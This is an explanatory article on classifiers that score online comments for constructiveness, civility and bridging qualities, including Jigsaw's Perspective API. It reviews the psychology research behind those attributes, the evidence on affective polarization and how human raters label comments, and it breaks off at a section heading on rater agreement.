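# Classifiers that score online content as constructive or prosocial: their theory, their validation against human labels, and the disputes over their use

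## What constructiveness and civility classifiers are

A constructiveness or civility classifier is a computer model that scores a piece of writing, usually a comment under a news article or a post on social media. The score, usually between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the text is to have a desirable quality such as curiosity, compassion or sound reasoning. News sites can use these scores to sort comments or to help moderators decide which ones stay up. Since 2024, researchers have also used them to reorder real social media feeds. The technique comes from older classifiers that detect insults, threats and hate speech.

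The best-known scores of both sorts come from Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened in 2017. According to Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), a website's software sends the service a string of text, and the service returns a probability for each quality. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* describes the service as a way to predict how others in a conversation are likely to perceive a comment.

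Perspective's main score is for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The score does not depend on whether the comment is true. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) includes sample comments on climate change. One that accepts that the climate is changing and ends "If you think differently you're an idiot" scored high for toxicity, while "Climate change is occurring but humans have little impact if any for its cause" scored low.

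### The terms of measurement

Each quality that a classifier scores is called an attribute, and a text gets a separate score for each one. For example, a reader might comment under an article on library closures: "The council shut our library in March, and my son now does his homework on the bus. Could the school open its hall?" This comment ought to score high for personal story, fairly high for curiosity, and low for moral outrage.

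Developers train a classifier on the judgements of raters, people who read texts and record whether each one has the attribute. A human label is one rater's judgement or the combined judgement of several. If four out of five raters find a personal story in the library comment, its label is 0.8, or "yes" if the project uses the majority judgement. Developers adjust the classifier until its scores come close to the labels on thousands of such examples, then check it on labelled comments that they kept out of training.

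Raters work from a codebook, a set of written definitions and examples. If the codebook counts a personal story only when it supports a claim, the library comment qualifies but "I grew up next to that library" does not.

Constructiveness is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. Readers have to judge it from indicators, such as the proposal about the school hall in the library comment. Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Constructive Comments*, turned such indicators into a questionnaire for 12,000 news comments. Raters marked whether a comment offered a solution, specific points, evidence, a personal story, or something substantial that encouraged dialogue. They also marked irrelevance, disrespect, lack of substance, sarcasm and provocation, and judged whether the comment was constructive overall.

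A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the quality that the researchers claim to measure. It can be reliable without being valid. Crowd raters in the 2020 project labelled "Any kind of segregation is abhorrent and cannot be accepted" constructive. A professional moderator whom the researchers asked to check the labels disagreed because the comment was short, proposed nothing and left no room for other views. A second crowd might well give the same label, which would make it reliable, but the moderator could still be right that the comment was not constructive. She agreed with the crowd on 87% of a sample of 100 comments, and where they disagreed, the crowd had usually called the comment constructive and she had not. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), which presents a labelled dataset built with Jigsaw,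 makes the general point that high agreement between raters does not show whether the concept they are applying is valid.

### Competing definitions

Nobody can judge validity without a definition, and researchers have not settled on one.

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues call Jigsaw's version of the attribute "constructive" when they describe their dataset and "reasoning" when they define it. A comment qualifies if it makes specific or well-reasoned points that help readers understand the topic more fully, "without disrespect or provocation". This definition makes civility a requirement, so even a well-argued comment does not qualify if it contains an insult.

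*Constructive Language in News Comments* (Kolhatkar and Taboada, 2017) bases its definition of constructiveness on a survey of online users. Under this definition, a constructive comment aims to create a civil dialogue, stays relevant to the article, does more than provoke an emotional response, and typically supports specific points with evidence. Although the definition mentions civility, raters judged toxicity separately, and it was nearly as common among constructive comments (17.89%) as among the others (21.42%).

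Answers to the 2020 questionnaire support the same conclusion. Kolhatkar and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find which characteristics best predicted whether a comment was judged constructive overall. Lack of substance counted against a comment about three times as heavily as disrespect or provocation did. The researchers also ran the comments through Perspective and found almost no correlation between constructiveness and toxicity (−0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1). Inverting a toxicity score would therefore not measure constructiveness, at least for comments like these, which the newspaper had already moderated and which rarely contained strong abuse.

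Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, use "constructive" differently. They study how people respond to hate in English and Danish social media comments. By their definition, a text has constructive elements if it signals disapproval of hateful or hostile behaviour, or sides with, shields or comforts a victim. Reasoned criticism and calls for more respectful debate count, but a bare accusation of racism does not. Raters judged hatefulness separately, and a text can be both hateful and constructive.

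*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on social media feeds, uses the broadest of these definitions because the term had to cover five quite different ways of choosing posts. It counts a post as "prosocial" if it is informative, constructive or pro-democracy, or if it bridges divides, so a dry but accurate news report qualifies.

The choice of definition can change how a comment is classified. In one comment from the 2020 project, the writer responds to an article about Hillary Clinton and women in politics by telling people to "stop whining", calling Donald Trump a "misogynist, racist buffoon" and Clinton "ethically challenged", and arguing that the next female candidate should be one who outshines her male opponent. Kolhatkar and colleagues class it as both constructive and toxic. It does not meet the letter of Jigsaw's definition because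 it is disrespectful. It presumably would not meet Dencker and colleagues' definition either, since it comforts no victim and gives no reasons for the charge of racism. A reply such as "Leave her alone, nobody deserves to be spoken to like that" would clearly meet Dencker and colleagues' definition but not Kolhatkar and Taboada's, because it makes no specific point and gives no evidence.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the word "prosocial" comes from social psychology, where it describes behaviour that a person intends to benefit others. A classifier's only input, however, is the text, and it is trained to predict how readers judged that text. It will therefore give a low score to a sincere attempt at kindness that readers find condescending, and it may give a high score to a cynical imitation of kindness. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues asked their raters to take the writer's point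 of view and consider the writer's feelings and intentions, so their labels reflect intention, but only as the raters guessed it.

Most people would accept that civility means respectful conduct in discussion, but researchers dispute whether that means good manners or respect for other people's equal standing. A courteous comment arguing that some group should lose the right to vote would be civil only in the first sense. Perspective's toxicity attribute emphasizes rudeness, so it seems closer to measuring manners.

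### From toxicity scores to bridging attributes

Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas, a think tank inside Google, and took its present name in 2016. Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the video game world. The staff concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, which probably explains why the definition of toxicity depends on whether someone would leave.

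Perspective, a Jigsaw service that scores comments, opened in February 2017 with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia as testers. Human reviewers had labelled hundreds of thousands of comments, and according to Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research group behind the service, it scored a new comment by its similarity to those people had called toxic. Jigsaw later added separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity. It now reports more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages and almost two billion uses a day. In 2017 the Times allowed comments on only about a tenth of its articles, and it was later able to triple that number.

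Filtering out the worst comments doesn't bring the best ones to the top. At the launch, The Economist's community editor complained that less productive contributions often overwhelmed the really good ones, Nieman Lab reported. The same year, Napoles, Tetreault and colleagues took up this problem in *Finding Good Conversations Online*, labelling 2,400 comment threads from Yahoo News to find conversations that were engaging, respectful or informative. They judged constructiveness by thread, so a dull comment in a lively thread counts as part of a good conversation. Kolhatkar and Taboada judged single comments instead. Their team's larger collection, described in *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus* (Kolhatkar, Wu and colleagues, 2019), holds 663,173 comments on opinion articles in the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail.

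The two lines of work came together in 2020, when Jigsaw staff co-wrote the study of 12,000 comments from the Globe and Mail collection. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) is a dataset that labels faults short of abuse, including whether a comment is dismissive, condescending, sarcastic or unfair in its generalisations. It also records an overall judgement of whether each comment belongs in a "healthy" conversation.

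In April 2024 Jigsaw announced a set of experimental attributes for Perspective that score desirable qualities directly. It called them bridging attributes, because the theory behind them, which the next section covers, links them to better relations across social divides. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, list seven:

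| Attribute | A comment has it if it... |
|---|---|
| Affinity | refers to interests, motives or outlooks that the writer shares with another person or group |
| Compassion | identifies with other people's feelings, or shows concern, empathy or support for them |
| Curiosity | tries to clarify something or asks a follow-up question, to understand a person or idea better |
| Nuance | brings in several points of view to give a full picture, or adds useful detail or context |
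| Personal story | supports its claims with a personal experience or story |
| Reasoning | makes specific or well-reasoned points that add to understanding, without disrespect or provocation |
| Respect | shows deference or appreciation to others, or acknowledges another person's validity |

These attributes overlap. Kyrychenko and colleagues merged reasoning and nuance because their scores were so closely correlated. Definitions of respect also vary. A plain thank-you meets the definition in the table, while the one in *Annotator in the Loop* concerns courtesy towards views that differ from the writer's own. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues used "Bridging Benchmark Dataset" in the title of that paper's preprint, then changed "Bridging" to "Prosocial" in the published version.

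"Bridging" also refers to a kind of measure that doesn't analyse a post's text. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Bridging Systems* uses the term for mutual understanding and respect across divides, without the aim of making everyone believe the same things. One way to find content that serves this goal is to favour whatever wins approval from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate notes on misleading posts, works this way, as does Polis, a tool for public consultation. CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, designed a ranking method that combines the emotional tone of the responses to a post with the ideological range of the people who engage with it. Measures based on behaviour don't require a definition of good conversation, but they can't score a post until people have reacted to it. A text classifier can score a comment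 as soon as it is written, but the score depends on the definition the classifier uses. In one of their ranking methods, Stray and colleagues combined the two approaches by having the language model GPT-4o-mini estimate from the text alone, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat.

Nobody had trained GPT-4o-mini for that task. The researchers wrote the definition into an instruction, or prompt, and used the model's answer as the score. Another ranking method in the same study used a single long prompt and the larger GPT-4o to rate posts for many qualities, including outrage-bait and pessimistic framing. Prompting makes it easier to score a new attribute because it doesn't require thousands of labelled examples at the start. Human labels are still needed to check the scores, but that step is easy to skip.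 The GPT-4o method's developers labelled posts by hand to set its cut-off points, but the GPT-4o-mini scores were used in people's feeds without systematic validation.

Jigsaw also cites more capable general models as its reason for closing Perspective, explaining in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that there is now less demand for a standalone tool. The last day of service is 31 December 2026, and the company offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Websites that rely on the scores will have to get them elsewhere, and researchers who used them will no longer be able to rerun their studies on the same model.

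## The social-psychology theory behind the scored attributes

Most of the attributes are based on a theory, usually one that psychologists developed by studying people in an argument. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues started with more than 20 concepts, cut them to six after two pilot studies with crowd raters, and cited the research that supported each one. That research includes studies of pairs of students arguing in a laboratory, Wikipedia editors asking one another for favours, and Twitter users who get more likes when they sound angry.

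Anyone who ranks a feed by these attributes relies on four effects, each leading to the next. Suppose a gun owner comes across a comment by a supporter of gun control. First, the wording has to make her see the writer as thoughtful or decent. Second, that impression has to change what she does, such as by getting her to read on or reply without an insult. Third, her attitude to supporters of gun control in general, or to the other party, has to soften. Fourth, the softer attitude has to have some wider benefit, such as making compromise easier or violence less likely. An effect that occurs between two people in conversation may not occur when a stranger is scrolling, so the setting of each study matters.

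### Reasoning and nuance

The reasoning attribute draws on integrative complexity, a measure of how someone thinks about an issue. Trained coders score a person's writing from 1 to 7. The score is 1 if the writer accepts only one perspective on the issue, 3 if they treat other perspectives as legitimate too, 5 if they work out how the perspectives relate to each other, and 7 if they explain them all through a broader principle.

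Schmer-Galunder and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Kugler, Coleman and Fuchs for the idea. Kugler and Coleman (2020) set out the theory at length in *Get Complicated*. In most relationships, people agree on some matters and disagree on others, which leaves room for trade-offs. When a moral conflict becomes intractable, the dispute grows more complicated over the years, but each side comes to see it only as "us" against "them".

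To test this, Kugler and Coleman recruited 88 people at a German university and matched them into 44 pairs who disagreed about euthanasia, abortion or the punishment of sexual offenders. Each person first read a background text. In half the pairs, both people read a text that laid out the opposing views and related them to each other. In the other half, each person's text featured that person's own opinion and presented the other side's as a counterargument. The two kinds of text gave the same basic information but framed it differently. On euthanasia, for example, the first kind asked whether a painful fatal illness violates human dignity, while the second kind, in the version for supporters, stated that it does. The pairs then talked for about 20 minutes and tried to write a joint statement.

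All 22 pairs who had read the complex texts produced a statement, compared with 10 of the 22 pairs who had read one-sided texts. Their statements also showed more advanced political reasoning (3.59 against 2.10 on a five-point scale). Coders listened to the recordings and noted when people were stating their own position and when they were asking about the other person's. Both groups mostly stated their own positions, but those who had read complex texts asked more. For every 100 seconds of stating, the typical participant in that group spent about 15 seconds asking, compared with about 4 in the other group.

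This experiment fits the case for ranking in one respect, because the researchers changed only what people read, and Kugler and Coleman suggest that the media could learn from it. But the readers then had to seek a consensus face to face, which people scrolling through a feed don't have to do. Kugler and Coleman also concede that the texts may have told participants how to behave. The complex version began by telling them that it is important to consider different perspectives, and the other that it is important to have a clear one. The experiment had no comparison group that read a neutral text or none, so the gap between 22 pairs and 10 could mean that the complex texts helped, that the one-sided texts did harm, or both.

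The reasoning attribute also fits the theory only loosely. A comment arguing for one side can qualify as reasoning by making specific, well-reasoned points, but a coder would give it 1 for integrative complexity if it left no room for any other view. The nuance attribute fits better because a comment can qualify by bringing in several points of view, but it can also qualify just by adding useful detail.

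### Curiosity and respect

For curiosity, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues cite the same research on arguing pairs, particularly its discussion of questions people ask to understand the other side. For respect, they cite work on politeness, among other sources.

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson gave the standard account of politeness in the 1970s and 1980s. In their account, a request imposes on the person who receives it, and speakers can soften it in two ways. Negative politeness makes the imposition look smaller, with phrases like "Would you mind" or "Sorry to bother you". Positive politeness builds up the relationship with thanks, praise and friendliness.

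Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, turned this account into features that a computer can detect. They collected nearly 11,000 two-sentence requests from Wikipedia editors and from users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Five American raters judged each request on a sliding scale, imagining that a co-worker had sent it by email. Requests that expressed gratitude scored 0.87 above average, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.7. Hedges raised scores slightly, and phrases such as "In fact" lowered them. The effect of "please" depended on its position. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence ("Could you please say more") scored 0.49, but those with it at the start ("Please do not remove warnings") scored −0.30, presumably because it introduces an order there.

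A classifier with these features told the politest quarter of the Wikipedia requests from the rudest quarter 83.8% of the time, while new raters scored 86.7%. On Stack Exchange requests, after training only on Wikipedia, it scored 67.5%, against 80.9% for people. So wording shapes how readers see a writer, at least for requests that are plainly polite or rude. The researchers left the middle half out of this test because raters agreed about it much less often.

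Politeness also depends on the relative power of the writer and the reader. Brown and Levinson's theory predicts that people with more power will be less polite. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that polite Wikipedia editors were more likely to win elections to higher status, but became less polite after winning. On Stack Exchange, the users with the highest reputations were less polite than those with the lowest. According to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), recent models of polite speech treat it as a compromise between being accurate, making the listener feel good, and appearing both kind and honest. A courteous comment may therefore reflect regard for the reader, a junior person's caution, or concern for the writer's own image.

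People in an argument seem to value signs that the other person is willing to engage thoughtfully with their view. *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) studied the language that shows this willingness, or receptiveness, and trained an algorithm on ratings of such messages. When government executives discussed contentious policies, those whom the algorithm and their partners rated as more receptive struck others as better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict this. Wikipedia editors who wrote receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. People who followed a written recipe based on the algorithm's findings seemed more persuasive and more attractive as future collaborators.

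In a larger follow-up, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues retrained the algorithm on messages from 2,860 people replying to someone they disagreed with about policing or about sexual assault cases at universities. Raters who disagreed with the writers then judged how receptive the writers were. Each rater saw two writers and ordered them the same way as other raters 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The algorithm did about as well (60.7%), while a model trained on the politeness data reached 54.8%.

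These figures support the first step in the theory, that some wordings come across as receptive, but they also show that readers of the same short message often disagree about whether it does. Politeness is a poor substitute for receptiveness. Slides on this research from the Harvard Kennedy School report that people told to sound more receptive use politeness and formality instead of engagement.

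The algorithm's weights also fit poorly with Jigsaw's list. Phrases such as "I understand that" and "I agree" raise the receptiveness score most, while negations, "just" and "only" lower it. "Because" and "therefore" also lower it very slightly, though one would expect these words in a comment that scores high for reasoning. Two attributes that a ranking formula adds together may affect a reader's impression in different ways.

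The follow-up supplies most of the direct evidence for the second link, from impression to behaviour. In one study, 119 pairs of government executives argued by text chat over five rounds. At the start, partners' receptiveness was essentially unrelated (a standardised coefficient of 0.02). Over the later rounds, each person's receptiveness tracked what the partner had just shown (0.30), and nearly all the movement came from the person who had begun less receptive. In the discussion forums of two online courses, receptive posts also drew receptive replies from students who disagreed, but the relationship was weaker (0.11) and fell to 0.06 after adjustment for the topic and each student's usual style.

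In the strongest test, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 729 writers to training in receptive language and had all of them answer a political opponent. Another 2,328 people, who shared the opponent's politics, then read the exchanges and wrote back to the writers. Replies to the trained writers were more receptive, and the increase was about a seventh of the change that training had made in the writers' own language. Part of this effect was imitation, but 38% of it came from readers using a different receptive habit from the writer's, as when a writer's hedging led the reader to express more agreement. Yeomans and colleagues take this as a sign of real engagement with the other person.

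This design is closer to a comment section than most, since each reader was a stranger to both people in the exchange. But the researchers required each reader to spend at least two minutes and write three to five sentences, whereas someone scrolling through comments can read and move on, leaving no reply that could show any change.

Minson and Chen (2022), in *Receptiveness to Opposing Views*, argue that receptiveness develops between people as they interact and depends heavily on how the other person behaves. On that view, a score for a single post can capture only one side's contribution. Yeomans (2022) described in a talk an experiment with 1,104 participants in which the effect of the static recipe faded over time, while the effect of an automatic coach that gave each person immediate feedback grew.

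### Compassion and personal story

Compassion in a comment is roughly the written sign of perspective-taking, the effort to imagine someone else's situation and feelings. A good deal of research connects perspective-taking and empathy with better conversations, but Yeomans and colleagues point out that much of it measures what goes on inside a person, not what that person should write to convince an opponent that the effort is real. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues support the attribute with studies of supportive language, but these studies don't test whether compassionate posts change how political opponents see each other. Compassion for victims also evolved in small groups whose members depended on one another, and *Morality in the anthropocene*, a 2024 review, argues that such responses often fit the internet badly.

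Many more studies have directly tested the idea behind the personal story attribute. Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) ran 15 studies for *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*. In the first, they asked 251 people what would make them respect an opponent's opinion on a moral issue. About 56% said facts and statistics, and 21% said personal experience.

People reacted the opposite way when they judged specific opponents. In one study, 177 participants read about people who disagreed with them on taxes, coal and guns. Some opponents had formed their view through experience, such as losing a job after new coal regulations, and others through facts they had read. Participants had more respect for those who relied on experience (4.90 against 4.46) and thought them more rational. Kubin and colleagues explain that in a moral dispute people distrust the other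 side's facts, since they can always find a rival statistic, but rarely question something that happened to the speaker. They argue that opponents whose reasons seem true also seem more rational, so people respect them more.

The respect gained by sharing a personal experience depends on details that a classifier may not detect. The experience has to be relevant to the issue. An opponent who explained a view on guns by describing a bankruptcy got no more respect than one who cited facts. Participants rated their respect at 5.34 for someone whose experience involved harm, such as using a gun to protect a family from an intruder, 4.55 for someone whose experience involved no harm, such as taking a firearm safety course, and 3.95 for someone who cited facts. Under Jigsaw's definition, a personal experience only has to support the writer's claims, so both gun stories would qualify. Stories had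 no advantage in disagreements that weren't moral, such as differing tastes in blenders.

Most of Kubin's participants read a short description of a stranger and immediately rated that person. This is closer to reading a feed than a conversation is, although the researchers had usually written the descriptions. In one face-to-face study, a research assistant posed as a passer-by in North Carolina and argued about guns with 153 people. Coders who did not know which approach the assistant had used rated the replies to personal experience as more respectful. The evidence from real media is more mixed. Comments under YouTube videos about abortion were more positive when the video told a personal story than when it gave information, but the two kinds of video may attract different viewers. In 137 CNN and Fox News interviews with guests from the other political side, hosts did not show significantly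 more respect overall to guests who relied on experience, though they treated them as somewhat more rational.

### Moral outrage and alienation

The dataset also includes two attributes that its makers regard as harmful, one of which is moral outrage, so that a feed can push down posts that have them. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, define outrage as anger, disgust or similar emotions that people feel when they think their own morals have been breached, and that lead them to blame someone or want them punished. They trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets about public controversies, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users.

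Users who received more likes and shares for an outraged tweet expressed more outrage the next day. The effect is small. Someone who usually got five likes and shares per tweet but got ten for an outraged one would express 2–3% more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that these increases can add up over time and across a network, and that people with large followings may see much bigger jumps in feedback. Because tweet histories cannot establish causation, the team also ran two experiments with 240 people in a simulated Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a new network, then repeatedly chose which of two tweets to post. Those whose network was full of outrage mostly began with an outraged tweet, and people learned to choose more outrage when it earned more likes.

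Participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people learn what an audience rewards. They don't show whether people become angrier, and Brady and colleagues say they measured the expression of outrage, not the emotion. The result also matters to the case for re-ranking, for a reason the four links leave out. If a feed shows outraged posts to fewer people, the writers get less reward and may write fewer such posts, even if no reader's opinion changes.

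A second study, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), is among the few sources of evidence from strangers reading posts. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users in real time how outraged they were about their own tweets, then asked other people to judge. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers had reported, and those who spent more time on social media learning about politics overestimated it by more. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to believe that whole groups were angrier, more hostile to their opponents and more extreme.

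Here wording does affect beliefs about a group, but in a harmful way. This supports showing less outrage more than it supports showing more curiosity. It also complicates the labeling of outrage, because a rater who reads an outraged tweet is in the same position as Brady's observers and is likely to record more anger than the writer felt.

Alienation covers language that treats an opposing person or group as less human, inferior or outside the norms of society. The worry is that such language persuades an audience to deny the group the moral consideration they give their own members. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues claim that bridging requires less of this animosity, citing a conceptual argument in the *Bridging Systems* paper. Yeomans and colleagues found that partisans already expect the other side to dislike and dehumanise them more than it does, which makes the worry plausible. A feed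 with many such posts would presumably do nothing to correct that expectation.

Outrage is also useful because it moves people to punish wrongdoing, cooperate and join campaigns for social change. Brady and colleagues warn that the way platforms treat outrage can influence which movements succeed. The classifiers' critics and makers disagree on the political question of whether a company should have that power.

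### Manners and democratic respect

Zizi Papacharissi, a communication scholar, argued in *Democracy Online* (2004) that good manners are the wrong standard for political talk. She used "politeness" to mean etiquette and "civility" to mean respect for democracy and for other people's standing in it. A message was uncivil if it threatened democracy, denied people their rights or stereotyped a group. By this definition, "You're talking rubbish, look at the budget" is rude but civil. She examined 287 discussion threads in political newsgroups and found most of the messages civil. She worried that a rule against heated talk would also stop the robust argument that democracy needs.

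In *Comparing a BERT Classifier and a GPT classifier for Detecting Connective Language*, Lukito, Chen and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier ways to score the quality of discussion and traced many of them to deliberative theory. In that tradition, which owes most to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, good discussion means that equals exchange reasons respectfully to reach agreement. Researchers therefore looked for evidence, justification, genuine questions, proposed solutions and replies to others. To measure civility, however, most of them looked for incivility, and Lukito and colleagues object that a comment without insults is not necessarily respectful.

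The researchers target connective language, which expresses a willingness to talk with people on the other side. Their codebook does not count saying "please" as connective, and it disqualifies a post for hate speech but not for swearing alone, a distinction close to Papacharissi's. They doubt that full deliberation is realistic in a country as polarized as the United States, where partisans often do not agree on the facts, so they look for language that might keep people talking at all.

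### From one writer to the whole group

The third link requires a reader to generalise from one decent opponent to the rest. Researchers usually justify this step with contact theory, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. He argued that contact between members of hostile groups reduces prejudice under suitable conditions, such as cooperation and support from the authorities. Lukito and colleagues use this theory as part of their case that connective language is promising. Yeomans and colleagues reason that a single receptive opponent stands out as a counterexample because American partisans now seldom know anyone on the other side and believe its members are unwilling to listen.

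Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, found across 515 studies that people with more contact usually showed less prejudice, with an average correlation of about −0.21. Allport's conditions strengthened the effect but were not essential. Many of the studies were surveys, in which tolerant people may seek out more contact. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*, therefore included only the 27 studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. In these studies too, contact typically reduced prejudice, but the effects were much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and no study tested these among adults over 25. Paluck and her colleagues concluded that the evidence was not yet good enough to guide policy reliably.

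Almost all of this work concerns people who meet, often repeatedly and with something to do together. A single post provides much less contact. Kubin and colleagues, though they have reason to favour brief encounters, cite research suggesting that one-off interactions with members of another group tend to increase intolerance.

The direct tests with text are more encouraging. In the training experiment by Yeomans and colleagues, people rated how trustworthy, reasonable, likeable and worth talking to they found the writer they had answered, and then typical holders of the writer's ideology. A single use of receptive language improved both sets of ratings. Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy Testing 25 Treatments to Reduce Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, compared 25 short online treatments, mostly texts or videos, on more than 32,000 Americans. Of these, 23 reduced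 hostility toward the other party. Those that introduced sympathetic, relatable people from the other side were among the most effective, and compassion and personal story scores ought to find posts of this kind.

Such changes tend to be short-lived. *Why Depolarization Is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 studies. On average, they improved feelings about the other party by 5.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gain faded within two weeks. The researchers then ran two large experiments to test whether combining or repeating treatments would work better. Neither approach made the change substantially larger or more durable. They recommend that reformers turn to the behaviour of politicians and the incentives that reward partisan conflict.

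Stray and colleagues offer an answer, though they do not name that paper. A survey treatment ends with the survey, but a platform can run a ranking algorithm indefinitely, so the algorithm's effect need not wear off. They also compare small shifts with the slow pace of the trend. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, the gap between Americans' feelings about their own party and the other has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so a lasting change of even a degree or two would offset several years of that widening. The disagreement is over whether constant mild exposure behaves like the booster doses that Holliday and colleagues tried, which added little, or more like a change of surroundings. Settling it would take field experiments that last for months.

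### Whether warmer feelings are the right target

Political scientists call that gap in feelings affective polarization, and it is the usual measure of whether a prosocial feed works. The fourth link assumes that narrowing the gap does some good. Stray and colleagues defend this assumption by listing harms that other researchers associate with affective polarization, including political intolerance, lower social trust, weaker support for democratic norms, more readiness to endorse misinformation from one's own side and greater difficulty in governing. They add in a footnote that some scholars find only limited evidence linking affective polarization to undemocratic attitudes or political violence.

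The best-known of these sceptics are Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, who wrote *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not* (2023). Earlier studies had mostly shown that people who dislike the other party also hold worse views about democracy, which doesn't establish that the dislike causes those views. In a series of experiments, Broockman and colleagues made people feel warmer or colder toward the other party, for instance by having them play a trust game with one of its supporters, who treated them generously or badly. Feelings changed a lot, but support for democratic norms did not, and neither did people's willingness to hold their own party's politicians to account.

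Voelkel's results support the same conclusion. The treatments that most reduced support for undemocratic practices corrected false beliefs about what the other side wants or warned about the collapse of democracy, rather than showing sympathetic strangers. A feed that selects for warmth could therefore make partisans feel warmer toward each other without reducing their support for undemocratic practices or political violence. The six-month field experiment by Stray and colleagues fits this pattern so far, since it slightly reduced affective polarization but had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence.

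Defenders can still argue that an experiment that changes someone's feelings for an afternoon may miss effects that take years of mutual contempt to develop, and that nobody can run an experiment to detect those effects. Stray and colleagues also distinguish hostility from disagreement. They call disagreement a basic feature of democracy and not necessarily harmful, so they don't have to claim that a calmer electorate would agree on more.

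Yeomans and colleagues make the more modest argument that prejudice against people with opposing views makes it harder for citizens to deal with each other and cooperate, which is a loss whatever its effect on democratic norms. If the benefit is easier cooperation, asking people whether they would talk to an opponent again measures it more directly than a feeling thermometer does. Kubin and colleagues asked how willing people were to interact with the person they had read about. Personal stories raised that willingness less than they raised respect (0.22 against 0.58 in the pooled estimate).

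## How human raters label comments, and how far they agree

A classifier learns the definitions drawn from this research only through the raters' labels. If raters apply a definition inconsistently, the classifier has little to learn from, and if they consistently apply it too narrowly, the classifier learns the narrow version.

### From a definition to a label

Labelling projects usually start with more attributes than they keep. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues ran two pilots to cut the list for Jigsaw's 2024 dataset to six. Each pilot used 40 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online tasks. The workers judged more than 200 posts per pilot, with about five judgements per post, and recorded whether an attribute was present and how strongly. An earlier Jigsaw project cut its list later, after comparing classifiers. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News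 Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, also explored compassion, nuance, similarity and respect, but kept only constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories because the classifiers for those three performed best. So an attribute can be dropped because people can't agree about it or a model can't learn it, even if it matters in conversation.

Codebook definitions that look clear on paper often prove unclear in use. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues found that one rater might take "compassion" to mean seeing things from someone else's perspective, and another might take it to mean empathy, which can mean either understanding a person's thoughts or sharing their feelings. The researchers revised the definitions during training based on the raters' feedback, then froze them. New difficulties still arose weeks into the work, and one rater reported that the group had to devise more specific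 definitions as they went.

Desirable qualities are rare in comments, so labeling a random sample wastes most of the raters' time. If 2 comments in 100 show compassion, 1,000 random comments will contain about 20 examples. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues therefore took comments from Civil Comments, an archive of posts on independent and international news sites from 2015 to 2017, scored them with an existing proprietary model, and kept a larger share of the high-scoring ones. This saves money, but if the old model gives low scores to an unusual form of compassion, such as a gruff joke that comforts someone, raters will seldom see that form and the new classifier will seldom learn to recognize it. In later batches the researchers also limited comment length and dropped comments containing "Trudeau" or "Canada" to reduce the amount of Canadian politics. They added 698 comments selected for terms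 that refer to people's identities.

Most projects have crowd raters label comments, each working alone from a template. The classifiers that Saltz and colleagues used were trained on thousands of comments, each rated by 3 to 10 people. A comment's final label was the fraction of its raters who said it had the attribute. A majority vote would give the same label to a comment that 6 of 10 raters called constructive and one that all 10 did.

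The fraction keeps more information, but it is crude with few raters, since three raters can produce only four values. If half of all potential raters would see curiosity in a comment, three raters picked at random will be unanimous, one way or the other, a quarter of the time, while ten raters will be unanimous about once in 500 cases. A label of 0.6 is also ambiguous, because the comment may be mildly curious, or it may be a rhetorical question that some raters count as curiosity and others never do.

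### Krippendorff's alpha

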